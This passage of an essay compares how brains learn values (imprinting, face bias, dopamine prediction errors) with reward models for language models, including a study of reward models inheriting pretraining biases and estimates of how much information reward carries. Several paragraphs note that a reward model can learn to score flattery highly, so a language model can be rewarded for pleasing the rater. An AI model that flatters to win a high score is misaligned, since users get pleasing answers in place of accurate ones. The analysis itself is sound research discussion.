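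This would make Marblestone care about LeCun's feelings in general, but embarrassment is about what LeCun feels towards him. Byrnes thinks the same circuit can explain that. It responds especially strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. A child mostly learns from such moments to want other people to feel good about him. The urge to hide, which Marblestone also mentions, would presumably need a separate circuit.

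The proposal rules out social drives that respond directly to what others see or believe, rather than to what they seem to feel, because the steering subsystem has reactions to pain and fear but none to things like saxophones. But embarrassment at someone else's belief could always count as a reaction to the feeling that goes with it. Byrnes has also changed an important part of the theory because of everyday experience. He used to think that people want someone's approval in proportion to how much they admire that person, but now thinks that how much they want it depends on how much is at stake.

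Nobody has found the circuit. Byrnes guesses that the "thinking of another person" signal is in the hypothalamus, and suggests looking for it by tracing where the brain's innate face detector sends its output. Rats will free a trapped companion only if they feel friendly towards it, which looks like an effect of f, but Byrnes points out that they might simply find a happy squeak rewarding. He calls his specific accounts of social drives "much more new and speculative" than the rest, and he still presents the May 2026 version of the paper as a sketch. It shows that a crude innate system could produce embarrassment in front of a scientist, but nobody knows whether the brain does it this way.

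### Chicks that follow boxes

There is much better evidence about the attachment of young birds. In filial imprinting, a chick or gosling learns to recognize whatever conspicuous thing it sees soon after hatching, normally its mother, and then follows it. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reviews decades of experiments on chicks. Researchers typically expose a chick to one of two objects, such as a lit rotating red box or a lit rotating blue cylinder, and later let it choose between them. They then calculate

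preference score = 100 × (approach to the familiar object ÷ all approach)

A score of 50 means the chick has no preference, and 100 means it approaches only the object it knows. Fifteen minutes with the box or cylinder produced a preference that lasted at least two days. An hour produced about the same average score, but after longer training it was harder to weaken the preference by showing the chick the other object. Chicks that spent four 50-minute sessions with a lifelike model hen could tell it from another model with similar plumage.

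The genome gives the chick some guidance, although it contains no description of a red box. According to *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks*, chicks have innate preferences for the colour red, for things that move by themselves and for face-like patterns, and these preferences direct their attention to likely companions. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* notes that chicks also prefer a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, to a box covered with scrambled pieces of one.

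These preferences are about as crude as Byrnes's theory requires. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011) summarizes earlier experiments in which chicks were as attracted to the fowl's head alone, or to a stuffed polecat, as to the whole fowl. Chicks that saw only moving points of light showed no preference between the pattern of a walking hen and that of a walking cat.

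The innate preference and the learned one also depend on different parts of the brain. McCabe reports that removing a small region of the chick's forebrain called the IMM before training prevents imprinting. Researchers have also created a preference artificially by stimulating the IMM with electrical pulses, at either 1.5 or 4.5 per second, for a total of five hours. The chicks later approached a light flashing at the rate they had received. But *Visual Imprinting in Birds* reports that the innate preference for face-like objects survives damage to the IMM.

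Byrnes's account of imprinting fits this separation. He suggests that for a few hours after hatching, an innate detector in the optic tectum (the bird's version of the superior colliculus) trains a predictor to recognize the mother, and that the predictor never changes after that.

The details fit Byrnes's account less well. One study found no significant difference in tectum activity between chicks that preferred an intact fowl and chicks that preferred a scrambled one, which neither supports nor rules out the location he proposes. Chicks also seem to learn patterns on the walls of their pen, so mere exposure may explain some of the learning that he attributes to a teaching signal.

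The innate preference still matters after the chick has learned. In one of the experiments Rosa Salva and colleagues list, chicks imprinted on either a stuffed fowl or a red box, and a day later both groups preferred the fowl. In another, chicks that had imprinted on a box shifted towards a fowl when they met one, while chicks that started with the fowl didn't shift towards the box. Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin similarly found in *The power of innate* (2022) that chicks always approached a fowl more than a box during training.

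A chick's early experience can attach it to a box, but its innate preference can partly undo that attachment when it meets something more hen-like. This counts against a simple version of the swamping reading, in which innate rewards only get learning started. However, attachment in a bird is weak evidence about how long innate drives continue to influence a human adult.

### Newborns and faces

Human newborns have a comparable bias. John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that infants come to recognize faces through two mechanisms, both described in *Face perception and processing in early infancy*. Conspec is an innate detector below the cortex that directs a newborn's gaze to anything with the rough geometry of a face. Conlern is a learning system in the cortex that gradually comes to recognize individual people. Conspec needs only a very simple description of a face, mainly three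 dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background.

In a 1991 experiment, Johnson and others showed newborns simple drawings of faces with the features either in their normal places or rearranged symmetrically. The newborns preferred to look at the normal ones. A 2005 study by Teresa Farroni and others found that newborns preferred upright faces only when the contrast was normal or the light came from above.

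Newborns have usually seen some faces before anyone tests them, so Rosa Salva and colleagues showed the same images to human newborns and to newly hatched chicks that had never seen a face. One image was a human face, and the other was visual noise with matching colours and a similar mixture of coarse and fine detail. The chicks could walk towards either image from the middle of a runway, while the researchers measured where the babies looked. Both species turned to the face more often, the chicks tended to stay near it, and the babies looked at it for longer. *Face detection mechanisms* adds that tortoises with no experience of faces also prefer them, and that researchers have reported the human bias within minutes of birth and in the womb.

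A rival explanation is that newborns may just prefer patterns with more features in the top half, as faces have, because the part of the retina that handles the upper visual field is more sensitive. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes a study in which newborns chose such patterns whether or not they were faces. By three months only the preference for faces remains, according to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*. However, chicks in a 2010 experiment preferred face-like patterns no matter how many features were in the upper half.

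Under either explanation, the genome has to specify only a crude bias. If the top-heavy explanation is right, the bias is even cruder, and three months of experience turn it into a preference for real faces. The location of the detector is also uncertain. *Fast Detector/First Responder* argues for a route through the superior colliculus, partly because much of a newborn's cortex is too immature to control gaze, but this evidence is indirect.

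Conspec makes the baby look at faces, so the cortex gets a great deal of practice with them and learns more about them than it otherwise would. Unlike the spider predictor, it doesn't have to label anything as good or bad. It directs the baby's attention, which doesn't yet amount to affection. The experiments show that a small innate bias can change what a large learner comes to know, but they don't show that Conspec produces reward.

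A computer model from 2012 shows how much a learner can get from this kind of start. Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman gave their program ordinary unlabeled videos and one built-in cue, noticing when a moving region of the image reached a still one and made it move or change. Hands cause most such events, so the program learned to find hands, first by their appearance and then also by their position relative to the rest of the body. People tend to look at what they are about to pick up, so the program also learned from these events to judge the direction of someone's gaze. It learned all this even though the cue contains no description of a hand or an eye. The program learned concepts, not values, but hands and gaze are the sort of thing a social drive would need to detect.

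### What makes a concept matter

A chick that hatches beside a red box may follow the box, and one that hatches beside a hen follows the hen. If chicks instead had an innate drive to flee from large moving objects, the first would presumably run from the box and the second from the hen. The drive makes the chick care about an object and determines whether it approaches or flees, but which object it cares about depends on experience. More generally, an innate reward makes some learned concepts matter, and it comes to be about whatever those concepts represent.

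This gives the swamping reading some support. Nearly all the content of Marblestone's worry about LeCun came from experience. If a language model has learned human concepts from human text, a simple reward may well attach to a concept people would recognize.

But values that depend on a large body of knowledge can still change. The same understanding of what hurts people can lead someone to comfort a friend or gloat over an enemy. According to Byrnes, the two reactions differ only in the sign of f. He may be wrong about that, but most people have had both reactions.

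After the girl's first spider, the cellar and the spider had equal weights because both were present when she flinched. Their weights differed only after the quiet hour. A language model whose reward comes from human ratings may likewise have one concept for being helpful and another for pleasing the rater. Until training includes cases where these lead to different answers, the reward alone can't determine which concept it attaches to, and the outcome depends on any initial advantage pretraining gave one of them.

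## Learned value in the brain and reward models built on pretrained networks

When someone shudders at the word "spider", the brain is predicting a reaction only a fraction of a second away. Many rewards are much further off. A student may revise for weeks before an exam result arrives, so something has to make an evening of revision seem worthwhile long before then. In theories of reinforcement learning, that is the job of the value function. The value of a situation s is

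V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one a step later, and so on. E means the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The student could wait for the result and then work out which evenings had helped, but that would mean remembering all of them. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, uses each estimate to correct the one before it. When the learner moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r on the way, the reward prediction error is

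δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and V(s) changes by αδ, where α sets the speed of learning. If V(s) is accurate, δ averages out to zero.

Suppose a rat hears a tone, then the click of a food hatch, and then gets a pellet worth 1. All values start at 0 and γ is 0.9. To keep the numbers simple, α is 1, so the rat corrects each error in full. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so the value of waiting for it stays close to 0.

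| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the click | Error at the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

On the first trial, the pellet is a surprise, and the error raises the value of the click to 1. On the second, the click is the surprise, and the error raises the value of the tone to 0.9. By the third, only the tone is surprising. If the hatch is then empty, the error at that moment is 0 − 1 = −1. The same shift takes many more trials with a smaller α. As with the toddler and the biscuit tin, only the value function has changed.

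### The dopamine evidence

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave a lot like the errors in the table. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from monkeys that learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the burst came when the light turned on, and the juice no longer had any effect. If the juice failed to arrive, firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) reports the same shift from food pellet to cue in 14 rats.

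The monkeys' neurons responded in much the same way to apple and to juice. The signal therefore shows how much better things have gone than expected but not what was good, so the rest of the brain has to identify that.

A later experiment showed that the bursts cause learning, which recordings alone can't show. A rat that already knows a light predicts food learns almost nothing about a sound added to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. But when Steinberg and others artificially stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in this kind of situation, the rats did learn about the added cue, as Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*.

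The neurons don't all use the same prediction, however. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, analysed recordings from mice that received drops of liquid in seven sizes at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. Some neurons switched from dips to bursts between the two smallest drops, and others between the two largest. If every neuron compared the drop with the average, they would all switch at about the same size. A 5-microlitre drop significantly raised firing in 13 of the 40 cells and lowered it in 10.

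Their explanation is that the cells differ in how heavily they weight good surprises relative to bad ones. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10, with equal probability. A predictor that gives positive errors three times the weight of negative ones settles at the value V where 3(10 − V) = V, which is 7.5. One with the opposite weighting settles at 2.5. The mouse data fit this, because the cells that responded more steeply to good surprises also switched at larger drops. A range of predictions holds information that an average loses. In *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (2020), Dabney and Kurth-Nelson give the example of a game character jumping a gap, who will either land safely or fall, while the average of those outcomes is something that never happens. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) found similarly varied predictions in the cortex of primates.

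### Challenges to the prediction-error account

Dudhabhate and Costa call the basic dopamine finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but they expect researchers to either heavily revise the temporal-difference theory or abandon it. Some of the theory's problems look fixable. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and many don't signal anything like a prediction error. Dopamine also ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the error should be zero. A small change to how the theory has value grow near a goal can produce these ramps, but *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) found that they depend on the time between trials, which this kind of change doesn't obviously explain.

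The speed of learning is a more serious problem. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to associate a tone with sugar water. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn the association, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. The second group therefore learned in about the same total training time with a tenth as many rewards. A temporal-difference model can match this if α is ten times larger for the second group, but the standard theory doesn't explain why it should be.

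Burke and colleagues favour a different theory, which they trace to *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022). On this theory, a reward prompts the animal to learn what came before it, whereas temporal-difference learning predicts forward from the cue. The two sides still disagree about the evidence. Qian and others found that extra rewards weakened a learned association more when they came without a cue than when they followed a second cue, and concluded that the animals were predicting forward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as alike, in which case a reward that followed the second cue would still support the link between cue and reward.

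For the comparison with language models, it doesn't matter much who wins this argument, since both theories combine innate rewards with learned cues.

A rat might learn that a tone comes before a light, and later that the light comes before food. The tone has never come with food, but a rat with a good world model could infer that it predicts food. In simple temporal-difference learning, which has no such model, the tone would have no value until the rat had heard it again and seen what followed. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that rats' dopamine neurons respond to the inferred value of cues that have never come with reward. So what the animal knows affects both the situations that the error signal evaluates and the signal itself.

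### How developers make a reward model

Developers have no ready-made reward, comparable to food for an animal, for training a chatbot to give helpful answers. People could score the answers, but reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can conveniently supply. Developers therefore often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.

They usually start from a pretrained language model, often one that has already had some training in following instructions. They replace the part that outputs probabilities for the next token with one that outputs a single number, the score r. Then they collect pairs of answers to the same request, along with a person's choice between the two. The standard method assumes that

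probability of the person's choice = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

which is large when the network gave the person's actual choice a low probability.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. One answer gives times for soft and hard eggs, and the other praises the question and discusses the history of breakfast. The rater chooses the first, but the untrained reward model scores it 0.5 and the second 1.5. The model therefore assigns the rater's choice a probability of σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, and the loss is about 1.31. If training raises the first score to 1.5 and lowers the second to 0.5, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

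The loss pushes the gap between the scores wider with a strength of 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which drops from 0.73 to 0.27 in this example. This is also a kind of prediction error, because it is the difference between the rater's choice, counted as 1, and the probability the model gave that choice. But the loss depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, and the comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good.

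Training a reward model on a choice between two answers about eggs also changes its scores for answers about rice, because the network represents both sets of answers with features it learned in pretraining, such as directness or flattery. How much each score changes depends on how pretraining organized those features.

Reinforcement learning on maths problems and code, where a program checks the answers, often uses neither a reward model nor a value function. The language model writes several answers to the same problem, and their average score replaces the prediction a value function would make. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then counts as 0.75 better than expected and each wrong one as 0.25 worse.

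### Comparing the two scorers

| | The brain's value function | A reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Innate drives, which respond to things like food and pain | People's choices between answers |
| What is innate | The drives and the basic learning machinery | Nothing, although developers choose the network's design and the loss |
| What earlier learning supplies | A world model that is still growing | A pretrained network |
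| Whether it keeps learning | Yes, throughout life | Usually not during reinforcement learning, unless developers update it |
| What corrects it | The rewards that actually follow, and the state of the body | New choices by people |

The table compares a reward model with the value function because both are learned predictors. However, once developers use the reward model, its output becomes the language model's reward, which is the role innate drives play in the brain. This makes its mistakes harder to correct. A rat that overrates an empty hatch gets a negative error when it opens the hatch. But if a reward model overrates flattery, the language model gets a high score every time it flatters someone, and nothing in the training run detects the mistake. People have to notice the problem and supply new comparisons.

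The body can also change the brain's values without the animal learning anything new about the world. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let rats fill up on either food or sugar solution, then offered them a choice between the two. The dopamine response to the one they had just eaten or drunk fell quickly, and returned to its earlier pattern when the rats were hungry again. A standard reward model has no equivalent of being full, so it can give the same reward for a compliment however many times it has already rewarded one.

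Raters' innate drives have some indirect effect on a reward model, because it is trained on choices that those drives influence. If raters choose flattering answers because flattery is pleasant, the model will learn to score flattery highly, without acquiring the reward systems that led to those choices.

### What reward models inherit from pretraining

If a reward model starts as a pretrained network, some of its judgments may come from pretraining rather than from the raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten open-weight reward models, which anyone can download and run. All ten ranked high on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Six were built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models.

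In earlier work, some of the same researchers used reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

To test whether this was a fluke, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They took the candidate answers from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to other people. For each question, they ranked the words by score and compared the median ranks of the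 two groups.

On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on questions about the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages differed by about four-tenths of a standard deviation). Among the ten highest-scoring answers to the positive questions, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they also favoured communion overall, and the gap is smaller than the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" suggests.

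A second dictionary, of moral words, gave less clear results. When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference went the same way when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models may simply give those words higher scores whichever question they are asked. The agency and communion results are more convincing because those differences reversed between the two questions.

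Another weakness of the sample of ten is that three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. Size is an unlikely explanation for the split, though, because the same split appears in small Gemma and Llama language models of similar size that haven't been turned into reward models. Gemma 2 2B gave relatively higher probabilities to communion words, and Llama 3.2 3B to agency words. This was true of both the instruction-tuned and the base versions, so the difference was already there after pretraining.

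The other is a set of experiments in which Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from those two small instruction-following models, using the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing and never closed. The Gemma-based model had come to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, and the Llama-based model "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

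They then tried comparisons from a different dataset, Unified Feedback, which made little difference, but the number of comparisons did matter. They tried 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the gap between Llama and Gemma. That wasn't enough for a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma. A gap also remained in a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but their method deliberately preserves some of the original network's abilities, so it may have preserved its leanings as well.

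### How durable the inheritance is

These results are good evidence that pretraining affects the reward model, but weaker evidence that pretrained values resist a reward that opposes them. Few of the training comparisons can have been about the greatest thing in the world. A person's preference for a plain answer about eggs doesn't show how they rank love and freedom, so a reward model trained on many thousands of such choices must get that ranking from another source, presumably pretraining. The training also adjusted only a relatively small set of added weights, which may have preserved more of the original network than full retraining would.

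To check one of their measures, Christian and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to answer the "best thing" questions with one of ten authority words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", using 50 passes through 360 examples. The model then answered every held-out version of the question with one of those words. This wasn't reward-model training, and the held-out questions were close to the training questions. Still, the result suggests that more direct training can have a larger effect, since 360 examples that addressed the question replaced the model's answer, while tens of thousands that didn't had failed to close the gap.

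The comparison also covers only one-word answers. Christian and colleagues expect language models that learn from these scores to pick up the biases, which is plausible, but they didn't train any to test this.

### Prior and reward in the same score

It's tempting to picture pretraining on one side of a scale and reward on the other. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning from human preferences even seems to support this. If training rewards high scores but penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting point, the ideal result is

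π_new(y) = π_start(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

where π_start(y) and π_new(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after, β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first factor looks like the prior and the second looks like the reward.

Suppose a language model starts out twice as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love", the reward model scores "Freedom" 0.5 higher, and β is 2. The reward multiplies the odds by e^(2 × 0.5) ≈ 2.7, raising them from 2:1 to about 5.4:1. The factor of 2 comes from pretraining. If the reward model started from the same pretrained network and inherited the 0.5 advantage from it, the factor of 2.7 also comes from pretraining. If the reward model came from a different model family, the factor of 2.7 would include another network's biases.

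Knowledge and reward are similarly entangled in the brain. Its value function works with learned concepts, and the rats' dopamine neurons responded to values that depended on inference. A person's knowledge, like a language model's pretraining, is not a separate factor to weigh against the reward.

This lends some support to the claim that pretrained values survive reinforcement learning. A reward model isn't wholly independent of the pretrained network it is used to train, and where the raters' choices don't cover a case, its scores will tend to reflect what it learned in pretraining. Some of the pressure in training may therefore favour values that the language model already had.

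But this help is limited. Llama and Gemma both learned from enormous amounts of human writing, yet the reward models built on them ranked human values differently. This particular difference is hardly alarming, since love and freedom are both recognizably human things to value. Still, human values vary, and a developer who relies on a reward model inheriting them will get whichever ones the network happened to learn, mistakes included. The help also disappears when a program checks the answers, because pretraining affects which answers the language model tries but not whether the program marks them correct.

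The human case is even less reassuring, because innate drives keep supplying labels throughout a person's life. On the temporal-difference account, a tone that stops leading to food eventually loses its value, even if the rat remembers that it used to signal food. Learned concepts help the brain assign value, but innate drives eventually correct the values they produce.

Christian and colleagues mostly held the labels fixed and changed the network, so they measured the influence of pretraining rather than that of reward. Their two datasets are too similar to show the influence of reward, since both record people's ordinary preferences among chatbot answers. A better test would keep the same network and use labels from raters who wanted something quite different.

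## How much information reward delivers over a lifetime

The brain's innate drives keep supplying labels for as long as a person lives, so even a slow reward signal could add up to a lot of information. By the age of 20, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for

20 × 365 × 16 × 3,600 ≈ 4.2 × 10^8 seconds

Multiplying this by the signal's bandwidth gives the total information. A signal carries one bit when it settles a question with two equally likely answers, and nothing if the learner could already predict it. Nobody has measured the bandwidth of a person's reward signal, but recordings of dopamine neurons help narrow it down.

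### From dopamine recordings to a total

*Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that when an animal expects one of two equally likely rewards, the larger one produces the same burst of dopamine firing even if it is ten times bigger in one gamble than in another. The burst provides one bit of information by showing which of the two outcomes occurred.

Some responses are more finely graded. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, monkeys made bids that showed how much they valued a reward at that moment. The neurons' average responses distinguished three levels of bid at each of three reward sizes. If a single response could identify which of the nine combinations occurred, it would carry log₂(9) ≈ 3.2 bits, but these were averages over many trials, so a single response probably carries less.

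The number of responses matters more. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that 75–80% of dopamine neurons react to an unexpected reward within 100 milliseconds and that the burst lasts less than 200, so about five separate bursts could fit in a second. The true rate must be far lower, because most moments of an ordinary day bring no surprise. One surprise a minute is a plausible guess.

Even at that rate, the signal could carry more than one bit a minute, because its timing is informative too. A minute contains 300 intervals of 200 milliseconds, and identifying the one in which the signal arrives takes log₂(300) ≈ 8.2 bits. But much of the timing is predictable and therefore adds no information. For example, a child who bites into a cake can already see when the sweetness is coming.

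The number of separate signals is also unclear. Beeler and Dreyer (2019), in *Synchronicity*, put the number of dopamine neurons in a human brain at 400,000 to 600,000. If 400,000 of them each fired four times a second and every spike carried two bits, a typical figure for neurons in general, they would transmit 3.2 million bits a second. That is almost certainly far too high, since most of these neurons respond to reward in much the same way. Even if their messages differed, the cells that receive dopamine couldn't separate them. By one estimate, 100 to 200 dopamine neurons influence each neuron of the main type in the striatum at once, and many of them must fire within 40 to 100 milliseconds of one another to produce a clear signal.

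Still, the dopamine signal probably differs between brain regions. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* found that dopamine levels rise and fall together in some pairs of brain regions but not in others.

Individual dopamine neurons respond similarly to different foods, but the pattern of activity across a group of them may depend on the food. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (2019), Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues gave rats two equally liked flavours of drink and switched the flavours without warning. Each neuron reacted about equally to either switch, but the pattern across 30 neurons identified the new flavour. It did so only in the first trials after the switch, while the flavour was still a surprise.

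The researchers found something similar in people, using brain scans and the smells of sweet and savoury food. From midbrain activity, they could identify the unexpected smell about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That is only about 0.06 bits per surprise, though a scan combines the activity of so many neurons that it may miss most of the information.

Stalnaker and colleagues suggest that the whole system might carry as few as 20 or 30 separate dimensions. This is a supposition, but it provides a number of channels for a high estimate:

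| Estimate | Surprises | Bits per surprise in each channel | Channels | Bits per second | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 per minute | 1 | 1 | 0.017 | 7 × 10^6 bits (0.9 megabytes) |
| Middle | 1 per second | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.3 × 10^9 bits (160 megabytes) |
| High | 5 per second | 1 | 30 | 150 | 6.3 × 10^10 bits (8 gigabytes) |

The high estimate is 9,000 times the low one. The assumption that contributes most to this range is how often surprises happen, which differs by a factor of 300 between the two estimates. The number of channels differs by a factor of 30, but it is the assumption most likely to put the answer outside the range. If every dopamine neuron were its own channel, the total would be about 20,000 times the high estimate.

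The high estimate probably overstates how much information reward delivers. The rats liked both drinks equally, so a signal that distinguishes them carries information about what was unexpected rather than how good it was. Many bursts also follow learned cues, so they partly repeat information the brain already has. But dopamine may not be the only teaching signal. If Byrnes is right that the brain has hundreds or thousands of predictors that learn from innate reactions such as flinching, each has its own signal. A thousand of them at one bit a minute would add 17 bits a second, which is still well within the range.

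A short reward function can produce a long signal. If the innate part of the function takes 100 kilobytes to write, a lifetime of rewards can't reveal more than 100 kilobytes of information about it. The rest of the signal is information about the world, such as which berries are sour.

### What comes in through the eyes

Vision alone supplies much more than this. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that an optic nerve can carry at most 100 million bits a second, from a million fibres that each fire up to 50 times a second at two bits per spike. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports lower measured rates, averaging 13 and 21 bits a second per cell in two groups of guinea pig retinal cells, and only two or three in rabbit cells when the stimulus was a flashing spot. A million cells at the guinea pig rates would carry 13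 to 21 million bits a second. *The restless brain* estimates that a million bits a second leave the retina and only 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives the input.

Over 20 years, one optic nerve would therefore carry between 4 × 10^14 and 4 × 10^16 bits, or 50 terabytes to 5 petabytes. The lowest figure for the visual cortex gives 4 × 10^12 bits, which is still nearly 70 times the high estimate for reward. The largest visual figure is six billion times the smallest reward figure.

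The optimists are right that reward delivers far fewer bits than the senses do, but most of what reaches the eye repeats what it received a moment before, and a person learns very little of it.

Human behaviour produces information at a tiny rate by comparison. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. A champion in a memory contest learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. The pack can be in about 2^226 orders, so the rate was about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister find rates within a few times of 10 bits a second in activities from Tetris to reading, and argue that people don't take in lasting information much faster than this either.

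At 10 bits a second, 20 years comes to about 500 megabytes. That is only about three times the middle estimate for reward, and less than the high estimate. If people learn from their surroundings this slowly, reward might supply a substantial share of what they learn.

There are reasons to doubt that they do. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains, the 10 bits measure how quickly a person can decide the outcome of a task, such as which key to press, and leave out information that doesn't affect that outcome. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement.

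A related objection is that the brain might absorb far more than people can report. Zheng and Meister reply by citing an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, so that they saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Even if the kittens' brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. This argument works well for simple statistics such as the angles of edges, which are much the same all over an image. But we can infer little from it about how much information it takes to learn what a thousand people look like, and a brain that learns by prediction can use details its owner never reports. In total, a person probably learns more than ten bits a second, but certainly less than the raw capacity of the optic nerve.

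### The same estimate for a language model

Language models are easier to measure, because developers know what goes into them. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord first estimates how much a model can learn from each token in pretraining. The limit is roughly 16 bits, the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits. Late in training, the model can predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text, so each token provides only about three bits of new information.

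In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model may generate many tokens before its answer is marked right or wrong. Ord notes that DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, so the model received less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take people an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt might use a million tokens, which would mean less than one bit per million.

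One bit is also the best case, since it requires a success rate of 50%. With success probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 1%, this is only 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and another failure is hardly news.

Suppose a developer used 10^13 tokens for pretraining and, generously, the same number for reinforcement learning. At three bits a token, pretraining would provide 3 × 10^13 bits. Reinforcement learning would provide at most 10^9 bits if each attempt took 10,000 tokens, and 10^7 if each took a million, so pretraining would provide between 30,000 and three million times as much. The reward totals happen to fall within the range for a human childhood and adolescence, though both depend on rough assumptions.

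Ord emphasizes that these are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either source. Developers can raise the limit for reward by giving partial credit. A score stored as a 32-bit number could carry up to 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. Rewards for ordinary chatbot answers are also denser, because the answers are shorter.

A small amount of information can still have visible effects. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference between their Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. Each comparison records a choice between two answers, so together the choices carried at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. That was enough to change how a network with billions of parameters ranked things like friendship and success.

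### The bits behind a correct proof

Byrnes uses a different kind of count in *Foom & Doom 2*. He imagines asking a model for a difficult mathematical proof and guesses how likely it is to produce a correct one after each stage of training. If a stage raises the probability from p to q, it contributes log₂(q/p) bits towards the proof:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits contributed |
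|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 10^−50 | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 |

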